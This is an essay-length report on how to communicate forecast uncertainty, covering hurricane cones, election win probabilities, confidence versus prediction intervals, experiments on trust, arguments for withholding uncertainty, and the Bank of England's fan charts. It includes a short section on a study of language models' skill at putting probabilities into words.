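In August 2004 forecasters expected Hurricane Charley to hit the Tampa area, but it turned earlier and came ashore much further south, near Punta Gorda. The town was inside the forecast cone and under a hurricane warning, yet many people were surprised. Kenneth Broad and colleagues, who studied that year's storms in Florida, described some residents who focused on the line down the middle of the cone and others who took its edge as the limit of the danger.

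The cone's widening also misleads people. In a 2016 experiment by Ian Ruginski and colleagues, people who saw a cone were more likely to believe that the storm would grow over time than people who saw a set of possible tracks. However, Lace Padilla and colleagues found in 2017 that people who saw a set of tracks thought a place was in more danger if one of the lines ran through it, although the lines were only a sample of the paths the storm might take.

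In August 2024 the Center began testing a version of the cone that also colours inland areas under hurricane and tropical storm warnings, where the earlier graphic marked only the coast. The change alerts people outside the cone who are at risk and shows them what to expect where they live, which the storm's track alone does not. It does not correct the impression that the storm will probably stay inside the cone, and the versions tested in 2024 and 2025 kept the two-thirds level.

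A 90% cone would fit that impression better. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally common in every direction, a circle containing 90% of them has a radius about 1.45 times that of a circle containing two-thirds. At five days, the cone would then reach roughly 290 nautical miles on either side of the expected track instead of 200. Many more people would be inside it, but the storm would miss most of them, so some might learn to ignore the cone.

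### Winning chances and vote shares

Election forecasters often give each candidate a probability of winning. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, and the errors in such forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The candidate wins if she gets more than 50%, which is one standard deviation below the forecast, so her chance of winning is about 84%. Someone who mistakes this for her share of the vote will expect a landslide in a close race.

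In 2020 Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes published experiments on how Americans read election forecasts. Some people confused the probability of winning with the share of the vote. People who saw a probability were also more certain of the winner than people who saw the expected vote share with a margin of error. In a game where voting cost money, participants voted less often when the probability made the result look settled, but differences in expected vote share had no such effect.

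People who see a candidate's chance of winning may be right to feel more certain of the result than people who see only her expected vote share. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote can be a strong favourite, and people who see only the share may underestimate her chances. A company planning for a change of government needs the chance of winning, but a citizen deciding whether to vote wants to know how close the race is, and "52% of the vote, probably between 48% and 56%" shows that more directly than "an 84% chance of winning".

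### Averages mistaken for individuals

Confidence intervals cause a more serious confusion, because they describe an average and people use them to predict individual results. Suppose a trial gives 400 people a memory course and compares them with 400 others. The first group averages 104 points on a test and the second 100, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages are about 102.5 to 105.5 and 98.5 to 101.5, so they do not overlap on a chart.

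A person who reads each bar as the spread of individual scores will conclude that almost everyone who took the course did better than everyone who didn't. But if we pick one person at random from each group, the difference between their scores has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21. The person who took the course would score higher only about 57% of the time.

Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman tested this confusion in 2020. Participants imagined a competition in which they could pay for better equipment, and saw a chart comparing results with and without it, with either 95% confidence intervals or 95% prediction intervals. Those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more and overestimated how much the equipment would help. In a second experiment, redrawing the chart on a wider axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animations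 that showed one possible outcome after another reduced it more.

Sam Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that experts make the same mistake. They ran similar experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, many of whom produce or interpret such results as part of their jobs. When the experts saw only the uncertainty about the averages, they overestimated the effects. Plotting the individual outcomes next to the averages largely corrected the error.

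These results count against simply adding more intervals to public advice. A press release that gives a correct 95% confidence interval for an average benefit may leave patients too confident about their own prospects. The solution is to report an interval for the outcomes individual patients can expect. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since Zhang's participants were already well trained.

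### Language models as paraphrasers

Even a well-chosen interval may reach people second-hand, because journalists paraphrase forecasts and many people now ask a language model to explain them. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models could put probabilities into words.

The researchers invented 100 forecasts of events such as floods and cancers. Each forecast gave the model 100 possible values for the event's probability, which were tightly clustered in some forecasts and widely spread in others. The model had to choose one of the seven terms on the IPCC's likelihood scale and one of seven terms for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a model scored well if it used stronger words for higher numbers and used all the words. The researchers call this "calibration",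 but it doesn't measure how often forecasts come true.

For likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best model scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 also always chose the same word for the same forecast, and its words were on average within about 8 percentage points of their published meanings. The models did much worse at describing the uncertainty, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and none of the nine scored above 0.40.

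For example, two of the forecasts put the most likely probability at 25%, but the 90% range for that probability was roughly 16% to 37% in one and 23% to 27% in the other. The models tended to choose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" however wide the range was. Someone who received only the phrase would miss most of the information in the range.

The uncertainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Nobody has defined "somewhat certain", so the researchers could check only whether the words followed the order of the numbers, and they deducted points from a model that avoided extreme words. When they measured uncertainty by the variance of the probabilities, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Most of the models were small, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Above all, the task did not allow the models to repeat the numbers, as a careful person would. Anyone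 using a model to summarise a forecast can ask it to keep the numbers, and an agency can make that more likely by putting the number, the range and the probability in one short sentence.

### What people read into a single number

People don't take single numbers literally either, so these misreadings alone don't count against publishing intervals. In a national survey that Rebecca Morss, Julie Demuth and Jeffrey Lazo published in 2008, almost all Americans given a forecast high of 75°F expected a range around 75 rather than exactly that temperature. Two years later, Joslyn and Savelli surveyed people in Washington and Oregon, who also expected forecasts to be wrong, and by larger amounts when they looked further ahead.

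So when a forecast omits the interval, people supply their own, which the forecaster cannot control. This may do little harm for tomorrow's temperature, since most adults have compared thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. They have far less experience to draw on when the forecast concerns a record flood, a new virus or the cost of a health care bill.

These private ranges can differ widely, as they did among local decision-makers before the 1997 Red River flood. Alder's mayor could put the chance of water topping the levee anywhere from 2% to 37%, depending on the error she assumed. Few of the misreadings of intervals described above would change her estimate that much.

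An interval is sometimes worse than a single number. A person who mistakes a temperature range for the daily high and low may be worse off than one who hears "35°F" and allows a few degrees either way. A patient who sees a narrow confidence interval may also trust the average more than one who sees no interval. A better format largely removes both errors, but a mayor who is given only "49 feet" cannot tell how far off the forecast might be, however the number is presented.

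### Formats for different decisions

The fourth premise therefore holds for only some formats, and the best format depends on who is deciding what. For a town with a known threshold, such as Alder, forecasters can write "about a 1 in 4 chance that the river will rise above the levee". Also stating the chance that it won't can help, since Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

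A general audience needs a best estimate and a range, in a sentence that makes clear what the range describes. The sheriff at Pagosa Springs, for example, could have written (the odds are invented here): "We expect the river to peak at about 16.9 feet. There is a 9 in 10 chance that the peak will be between 15 and 19 feet." Text is safer than a picture for a single quantity, because people easily mistake a picture of a range for something else. An agency that prefers a word such as "likely" should put the number beside it.

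Pictures can work well for people who make the same choice often and can learn to read them. In 2018 Michael Fernandes and colleagues had people decide when to leave for a bus, using different displays of when it might arrive. The best display showed 50 dots, each an equally likely arrival time, so users could count how many fell before they reached the stop. People who used it earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Text did less well, and its results depended on which probability the sentence gave. A commuter who may miss the bus needs to compare several departure times, and she can't do that with a single range.

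Patients need to know what happens to people like them. In the earlier example of a treatment with an average benefit of 4 points, a doctor could say that about 66 of 100 patients end up better off and 34 worse off. An agency that serves both patients and a health ministry should show two figures side by side, one labeled "for the average patient" and the other "for a single patient".

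## Whether stating uncertainty costs trust, and whether that could justify leaving it out

Suppose a health agency says that a vaccine prevents 60% of hospital admissions, but that the true figure could be between 45% and 72%. A reader might trust the 60% less, because it now looks approximate, and trust the agency more, because it was frank. She might still believe that the vaccine works, and get vaccinated or not for reasons unrelated to the range. Officials who worry about losing trust could mean trust in the number, trust in the agency, belief that the vaccine works, or willingness to get vaccinated, and whether the argument's fifth premise holds depends on which they mean.

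If people trust the number less, that is often no loss. The figure could be 45%, so someone who treats 60% as exact is making a mistake that the range corrects. It is more serious if people stop following advice that would have helped them, or if they trust the agency less, since they may then ignore its next warning.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. In the four online experiments, participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain or of tigers left in India. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some saw the figure with a vague caveat, such as that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then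 rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it. The table shows the average effects across those four experiments, in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.15 means there is about a 54% chance that a random person who saw the range would trust the number less than a random person who didn't. With no difference, the chance would be 50%. For the vague caveat, it is about 65%. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

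In October 2019, the researchers showed readers of a live BBC article one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less. This was the most realistic of the tests, though the 1,531 people who chose to answer the survey already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7 on average.

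Mentioning uncertainty didn't significantly raise trust in any of the five experiments, so they don't support the idea that openness builds trust either. Openness may raise trust in one way and lower it in another, so that the effects partly cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source was more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers, but notes that admitting uncertainty can also make a source seem less competent.

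These experiments took place in Britain and concerned facts about the past and present. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch the virus need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points. The range lowered it by 0.06, which could be chance, and the 95% confidence interval makes a fall much larger than 0.12 unlikely.

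In a second experiment, conducted in May 2020 with 2,309 British adults, some participants read a forecast that deaths from COVID-19 would average about 591 a day over the coming week. Some of them also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Kerr and colleagues found that adding ranges had no significant effect on trust in the numbers or their source, even though the top of this range was almost three times the bottom. Adding a vague caveat lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source.

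A vague caveat probably does more damage because it leaves readers to guess how large the error could be. Someone who reads that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" may suspect that the experts are guessing too.

Giving a range can sometimes reduce trust. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found in 2020 that people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, cite an experiment in which people found a source less credible when it gave a range for the risk of an acne drug's side effects. A fairly narrow range did not reduce credibility when it came from a local doctor instead of a drug company.

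The ranges that van der Bles and Kerr tested also had no stated probability. "371 to 1,081" could be a 50% range or a 99% range, so these experiments tested something less specific than the proposed prediction intervals. Stating the probability might change people's reactions, but Gaertig and Simmons found that people did not think less of advisers who stated a probability.

### A range for the sea and a caveat about storms

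In one American experiment, giving a range increased trust in scientists. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, surveyed a representative national sample. As Howe explains in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, some of the 1,174 participants read that global warming would raise sea levels by about four feet. Others also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. The second group trusted scientists more and thought the problem more serious. Giving only the worst case did not increase trust.

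Howe suggests that people already know nobody can predict the future exactly. A single figure for sea level far in the future may therefore seem less believable than a range. A single unemployment figure may not raise the same doubt, because few people wonder how statisticians count the unemployed.

Another group read the same range, then learned that stronger storms would push seawater further inland and do damage that nobody could predict. This extra information cancelled the benefit of the range. Howe told Stanford University (2019) that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds without overwhelming people with factors that nobody can quantify.

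Scientists should be careful with that advice. A family buying a house near the beach may need to know about storm surges more than whether the average sea level will rise three feet or four. If scientists give only the range of sea-level rise, they may earn trust by leaving out the larger danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was right to disclose that its 2007 sea-level range left out rapid changes in ice flow, even if this made some readers trust the range less.

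### Pooling the experiments

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined results from 43 articles, with nearly 63,000 participants. Admitting gaps in scientific knowledge made a message or its source slightly more credible, by 0.09 standard deviations. Admitting imprecise measurements or methods, often by giving a range, had no clear effect on credibility. It made attitudes to the subject slightly less favourable, by 0.15 standard deviations, but that figure rests on only three results. Reporting disagreement among experts made attitudes less favourable by 0.12. None of the three kinds clearly changed what people intended to do.

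Leaving out ranges to protect trust could backfire by making experts seem to disagree more than they do. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes research in which people trusted a source less when experts were split evenly between opposite views than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Suppose one agency forecasts growth of 1% and another 3%, and each thinks it could be wrong by 2 points. If they publish only those figures, they seem to contradict each other, even though their ranges of −1% to 3% and 1% to 5% overlap from 1% to 3%.

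*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the fifth premise. This meta-analysis covers 28 experiments that compared trust in a source with and without a statement of uncertainty. Stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust, and the difference was not significant in 23 of the 28 experiments. The result was the same in the seven experiments without major flaws.

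The 23 null results are weaker evidence than they sound. If stating uncertainty lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations, and each experiment compared two groups of 200 people, the standard error of the difference would also be about 0.1. Only about 17% of such experiments would find a significant effect, so 28 of them would produce about 23 null results on average. The pooled result is better evidence because combining the experiments makes a small effect easier to detect.

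Dries and colleagues also criticise the experiments because some control texts claimed certainty, while others just didn't mention uncertainty. The measured effect of giving a range may depend on whether the control text says "definitely 17%" or "17%". Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a summary of their paper, reports that 18 of the 28 control texts contained words such as "about" or "maybe". If the control group also reads a hedged figure, the experiment may underestimate the effect of stating uncertainty.

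The same summary reports that 27 of the 28 experiments used fictitious texts, and that almost all of them measured trust immediately after people read the text. But people know a real weather service or central bank from years of its forecasts, and that history may affect how they react to a range. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly communicating uncertainty affects trust. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one range does little immediate harm to trust, but much weaker evidence about what happens when an agency publishes ranges every week for ten years.

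### Opposite reactions

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. Some also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,001 people about extreme weather, then told them that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent in the United States.

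Mentioning uncertainty lowered people's trust in the evidence and its source when the evidence agreed with what they already thought, and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. In the hurricane experiment, people who read the message without the caveat trusted it much more if they already agreed with it, while people who read it with the caveat trusted it about equally whatever they had believed.

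People who thought the vaccines unsafe trusted a reassuring message more when it admitted uncertainty, which is encouraging for an agency that wants to reach doubters. However, the caveat did not make them more likely to accept that there was no link to Bell's palsy. Among people who already thought the vaccines safe, the caveat lowered trust in the message and increased belief in a link. An official who cared only about persuading people, and not about whether they understood the evidence, would have had reason to leave it out.

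The experiments used verbal caveats, so numerical ranges might work differently. Van der Bles and colleagues had found that people with positive attitudes to immigration and people with negative ones reacted similarly to uncertainty in migration figures. Dries and colleagues suggest that those figures may not have been controversial enough to produce opposite reactions.

### Trusting an agency and taking its advice

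People's trust in an agency need not match their willingness to follow its advice. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports experiments with 3,761 people that raised participants' trust in science but did not make them more willing to be vaccinated, wear masks, wash their hands or keep their distance. If a large rise in trust did not change these intentions, the tiny fall that stating a range might cause seems unlikely to change them either. But brief experiments cannot show what happens when people lose trust in an institution over many years.

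A fuller account of the evidence can change what people support. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and were just as willing to be vaccinated. Readers trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more, but those who read the persuasive one were more in favour of nuclear power. A government that wanted to build reactors could therefore have gained more support by using the persuasive message, even though people trusted it less.

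In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested the same trade-off with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. People who read about bad features became less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

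This is the best evidence that candour can reduce uptake, but the candid messages described drawbacks rather than uncertainty. Some people who learn that a vaccine has more side effects than they thought may have good reason to want it less. Readers given a range, such as "It prevents 45% to 72% of admissions", learn that the vaccine may work better than the central figure of 60% as well as worse.

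Telling people that the evidence itself is poor more clearly reduces trust. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports experiments in which some people learned how good the evidence for a health claim was. Those who read that its quality was low or uncertain trusted the claim less and relied on it less in their decisions. Those who read that the quality was high reacted much like those who read nothing about it. People seem to assume that evidence is good unless warned otherwise, so an agency that leaves out a "low certainty" rating gets more trust than its evidence justifies.

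### How uncertain findings spread

Stating uncertainty may also mean that advice reaches fewer people. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than 2 million tweets about scientific findings. Among tweets by the same person, those that were one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer retweets. People whose tweets were on average one standard deviation more uncertain than other people's received about 10% fewer retweets.

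Cautious tweets may also report duller findings, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 292 people read certain and uncertain versions of the same posts. Participants were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions. But one post originally said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. The certain version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" this effect, and the uncertain version said that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" absorption. The experiment compared exaggeration with heavy hedging, neither of which a careful agency would write.

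The result still matters, because overconfident claims may reach more people even if nobody prefers them after careful thought. An agency can do little about that by leaving out its own ranges, unless it is willing to compete with people who will always claim more. It could instead put a short range beside a plain statement, without hedges like "might potentially". The study didn't test whether such a sentence spreads less.

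### When a prediction fails

The comparison so far has been biased against stating uncertainty, because most of the experiments end before anyone learns whether the prediction was right. An agency that gives a single number may keep its audience's trust at first but lose it later if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

In 2022, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty costs trust in an online randomised trial. Participants read either a certain-sounding announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked or one that admitted uncertainty, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced. As Gretton and Mastroianni summarise the results, admitting uncertainty did not necessarily reduce trust at first. After the bad news, trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had read the uncertain announcement.

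Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and later evidence overturned this. Trust fell less when the authority had admitted uncertainty from the start.

In another experiment, from December 2020, 2,165 participants read statistics on the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, with or without a confidence interval. The interval did not reduce their belief in the statistics or their willingness to take the vaccine. When the results turned out worse than expected but still within the interval, people who had seen it lost less confidence in the vaccine than people who had not. Researchers have since run a similar test with failed inflation forecasts.

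A rough calculation shows how often predictions must fail before this protection outweighs the trust lost by giving a range. Suppose that giving a range lowers trust in an agency by 0.06 points each time, the figure from Kerr's 12 countries, though that figure may be due to chance. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a failed prediction lowers trust by 1 point without a range but by only 0.6 with one. The range then prevents a loss of 0.4 points per failure, so the agency keeps more trust by giving ranges if more than 15% of its predictions fail (0.06 ÷ 0.4). If giving a range lowers trust by 0.12 points, the threshold is 30%. An agency whose single numbers are often badly wrong would easily exceed either threshold, but one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature might not.

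This assumes that the range contains the outcome. The December 2020 experiment did not test outcomes that fall outside the range, which might leave people feeling more misled than if they had seen no range. Ranges that are too narrow would often miss the outcome, as the flu forecasters' ranges did in 2022–23. The trust an agency can hope to keep by publishing ranges therefore depends on whether it can calibrate them.

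### The case for leaving it out

Some researchers think that openness about uncertainty has gone too far. Magda Osman and colleagues argued in 2018 that the drive for more transparency about the uncertainty of the scientific process "does more harm than good". Applied to a particular piece of advice, an argument for silence would need to show four things:

1. Stating the uncertainty would lead some people to ignore the advice.
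2. Those people, or others, would be worse off as a result.
3. This harm would outweigh the costs of silence, including the trust lost if people find out.
4. Officials may withhold relevant information to prevent such harm.

Therefore, officials should leave the uncertainty out.

The evidence that stating uncertainty reduces trust is weak when the uncertainty is given as a numerical range, and somewhat stronger when people are told about drawbacks or poor evidence. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski considers a psychological defence of certitude that would support this claim: the public can't cope with uncertainty. He isn't persuaded, and people already cope with forecasts that give a chance of rain.

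Manski also assesses two defences that don't depend on anyone ignoring advice. One is that a single number simplifies decisions for people with little time or skill. That is true, but someone still has to weigh the chance of a flood against the cost of preventing it. A forecaster who gives the mayor only "49 feet" doesn't tell her how likely a flood is, which she needs to know to decide. If an official wants to spare people the calculation, it would be better to do it for them and say "raise the levee if it would cost you less than a quarter of what a flood would".

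The other defence is that a group needs an agreed number to act together. Two crews building opposite ends of a levee must aim for the same height, and Congress can't apply a budget rule if every member uses a different estimate. But a group can agree on a number for planning and still publish the range around it, as Manski proposed for the Congressional Budget Office. And if every town on a river treats the same forecast as certain, they will all make the same mistake if it is wrong. Manski concludes that certitude has some appeal in limited circumstances at most and should not be a general practice.

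The second premise requires officials to know that the advice is right for the people who would stop following it. Those people may have the least to gain from it. Suppose a booster lowers the yearly chance of a hospital stay by 1 in 100 for frail 80-year-olds, with a range of 0.6 to 1.4 in 100, and by 1 in 20,000 for healthy 20-year-olds, with a range that starts at zero. If both groups see the ranges, few of the older people have reason to change their minds. A healthy student who skips the booster to avoid a day of fever and a sore arm may be making a sensible choice, which a single national figure would have prevented.

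The premise is more plausible when one person's choice affects others. If the booster also stops people from spreading the virus, the student's refusal could put her grandmother in hospital. The advice should then give the benefit to other people, with its own uncertainty range, because officials can be just as wrong about transmission as about illness.

### John's argument against transparency

In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John gave another reason for saying less. Most of us can't check scientists' claims, so we rely on a rough idea of how good science works and trust scientists who seem to fit it. John points out that this idea may be wrong. If people think that good scientists never disagree or use judgement, seeing how scientists really work could make them distrust a reliable claim, and transparency would then leave them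 knowing less.

His main example is the "Climategate" affair of 2009, when somebody published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, a scientist described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He meant a way of presenting tree-ring data that had stopped matching measured temperatures, but many people took the phrase as proof of fraud. Inquiries found no fraud, though one criticised how a graph had presented the data. The emails were a very transparent record of scientists at work, and they made a sound conclusion seem doubtful to many readers.

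The worry about intervals is that people who expect exact answers from science will take a range as a sign of incompetence. There is some evidence that expectations matter. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people were shown climate projections in the form of ranges. Those who had first read that debate and uncertainty are part of science were more willing to act for the environment than those who had read that science seeks absolute truth.

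That experiment also suggests that telling people what to expect would help. Leaving out ranges would do the opposite, because each exact prediction leads the public to expect exact answers from science. John's argument is also much stronger against publishing scientists' private emails than against publishing a range. Readers need a lot of background to understand what a tree-ring specialist means by a "trick", but most people can understand "probably between 15 and 19 feet". The trust experiments also suggest that few people think much less of a source for giving a range, so the mechanism John describes, though real, seems uncommon here.

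John does show that transparency is not valuable in itself. An agency that publishes 400 pages of model code is more transparent than one that publishes a calibrated interval, but it probably tells the public less.

### Doubt as a product

Officials may also fear that someone will use the uncertainty they state against them. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product". If people believed that scientists were still unsure, smokers would keep smoking and governments would wait, so the industry did not need to prove that cigarettes were safe. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate on global warming.

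This is a real drawback of admitting uncertainty, but how serious it is depends on how scientists express the uncertainty. The tobacco companies relied on vague doubt, in which "not proven" could mean anything from "almost certain" to "nobody knows". Numbers make that harder. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's report estimated that the average male smoker had about nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. Even if the true figure had been half as high, smokers would still have had more than four times the risk. A range would have shown that scientists were now arguing only about how deadly cigarettes were.

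Campaigners for delay also rely on the idea that uncertainty is a reason to wait, which is often wrong. For Alder, larger forecast errors made a flood more likely, so persuading the town to doubt the forecast would have given it a reason to raise the levee. The sea-level experiment suggests that ordinary people can see this, since those who read that the rise could reach seven feet became more worried.

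Leaving uncertainty out of a recommendation would not stop such campaigners from exploiting it. They can find it in the scientific papers, as the tobacco companies did, and then accuse officials of trying to hide it.

### Being found out

In late 2020 Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, gradually raised his public estimate of the share of people who needed immunity to stop COVID-19 from spreading, from 60% or 70% to as high as 85%. He told The New York Times that December that he did so partly because of new science and partly because he thought the country was ready to hear a higher figure. When polls showed that more Americans would accept a vaccine, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He also said that nobody knew the true figure, and that it was probably between 70% and 90%.

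Fauci probably thought the figures he gave were possible, but he chose where in the range to land partly for the effect on his audience. Once people know that an adviser does this, they have to ask whether each later number is his best estimate or one chosen to motivate them. If Fauci had said "70% to 90%" from the start, his later figure of 85% would have fallen within that range, and people would have had less reason to accuse him of moving the target.

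A policy of leaving out uncertainty has the same weakness. It works only while people don't know about it, because people who knew would trust every official figure less, including reliable forecasts whose uncertainty ranges officials had no reason to hide.

Britain's handling of mad cow disease shows how reassurance can damage public trust. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The official inquiry, which reported in 2000, found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. But officials had been so anxious to avoid an overreaction that they kept reassuring people, and the inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed and had lost confidence in government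 statements about risk. Although nobody in 1990 could have given a calibrated probability that beef would infect people, the minister could have said that infection was unlikely but possible and explained what the government was doing about it.

We can't tell from one case how much trust candour would have saved. Some people would have stopped eating beef in 1990 if he had said this, which would have hurt farmers but been reasonable for a cautious parent.

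### The duty to inform

Leaving out uncertainty would need a justification even if it preserved trust. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth to a son in Scotland. Her obstetrician had not told her that women with diabetes had a 9% to 10% chance of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The doctor later explained that the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and that if doctors mentioned the problem, women would ask for caesareans, which she thought were not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

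In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the doctor should have told her. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of risks that matter to them, and may withhold a risk only in narrow circumstances, such as when disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. The court warned doctors not to use this exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor disagrees with. The fourth premise would allow officials to leave out uncertainty for that purpose.

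The ruling binds doctors, and a public agency is in a somewhat different position. An agency can't tailor what it says to each person, it may have room for only one sentence, and it has to consider people who would be harmed by someone else's choice. The first two differences may excuse it from putting every uncertainty into every message, as long as people can find the range elsewhere, but they don't justify hiding the range to change what people do.

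Preventing harm to others may justify overriding someone's choice, but it is a poor reason to mislead her. A government that thinks nurses must be vaccinated to protect their patients can require it and defend the rule in public and in court. It can also publish the evidence with its ranges, so that nurses who still object know what the rule is based on.

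## The Bank of England's fan charts and its move to scenarios

The Bank of England has published probabilities around its inflation forecasts for thirty years, and many other central banks do the same. Inflation is a hard case for publishing intervals because a central bank wants people to believe its forecast. Unlike a river's level, inflation depends partly on what people expect. Workers who expect prices to rise by 5% ask for bigger pay rises, and firms that expect higher costs raise their prices sooner. A range that made people less confident of the Bank's 2% target could therefore make the target harder to reach.

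### How a fan chart is built

The Bank drew its first fan chart in February 1996, when the Chancellor of the Exchequer still set interest rates and the Bank could only advise him. Bank economists Erik Britton, Paul Fisher and John Whitley explained in 1998 that the Bank wanted to avoid suggesting more precision than it had. It also wanted people to discuss the risks to the forecast instead of small changes in the central line.

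Forecasters begin with that line, which shows the most likely rate of inflation in each quarter. They base the fan's width on past forecast errors, so the fan widens further into the future, as the hurricane cone does. Until recently, the Monetary Policy Committee, which has set interest rates since 1997, could then adjust the width and skew the fan towards higher or lower inflation.

Suppose the most likely inflation rate a year from now is 2%, and past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The 90% band then runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%. If the Committee is more worried about high inflation, it can replace the upper half of the curve with half of a wider one, with a standard deviation of, say, 1.5 points, which changes the band to 0.4% to 4.5%. The chance of inflation above 3%, the level above which the Bank's Governor has to write to the Chancellor to explain,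 rises from 16% to 30%. The most likely rate is still 2%, so someone who looked only at the central line would see no change.

### How well the bands held

In 2003 the econometrician Kenneth Wallis compared the early fan charts with actual outcomes and found that the year-ahead bands were too wide and put too much weight on high inflation. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the fans for economic growth less so. They also tried quantile regression, a statistical method that estimates unlikely outcomes directly from current conditions. It did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

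Inflation peaked at 11.1% in 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). When staff reran their models with the actual energy prices, those prices accounted for about half of the error, and other global shocks explained most of the rest. The shocks do not fully explain why the Bank kept underestimating inflation after 2022.

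The Bank's recent errors had been much smaller. From 2015 to 2019, its inflation forecasts for one or two years ahead had a typical error of 0.6 percentage points, so a 90% range built from those errors would have extended only about 1 point either side of the forecast. The published fan was wider, but inflation rose far above that too. A single miss doesn't refute a 90% band, but the band doesn't show how far outside it an outcome may fall. That distance matters because 11% inflation is a very different problem from 6%.

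The failure also made it harder to decide how wide later fans should be. The table applies the Bank's typical one-year-ahead errors from three periods to a forecast of 2%, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

| Errors used | Typical error | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 0.6 points | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| 2015 to 2025 | 2.4 points | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 3.7 points | −4.1% to 8.1% |

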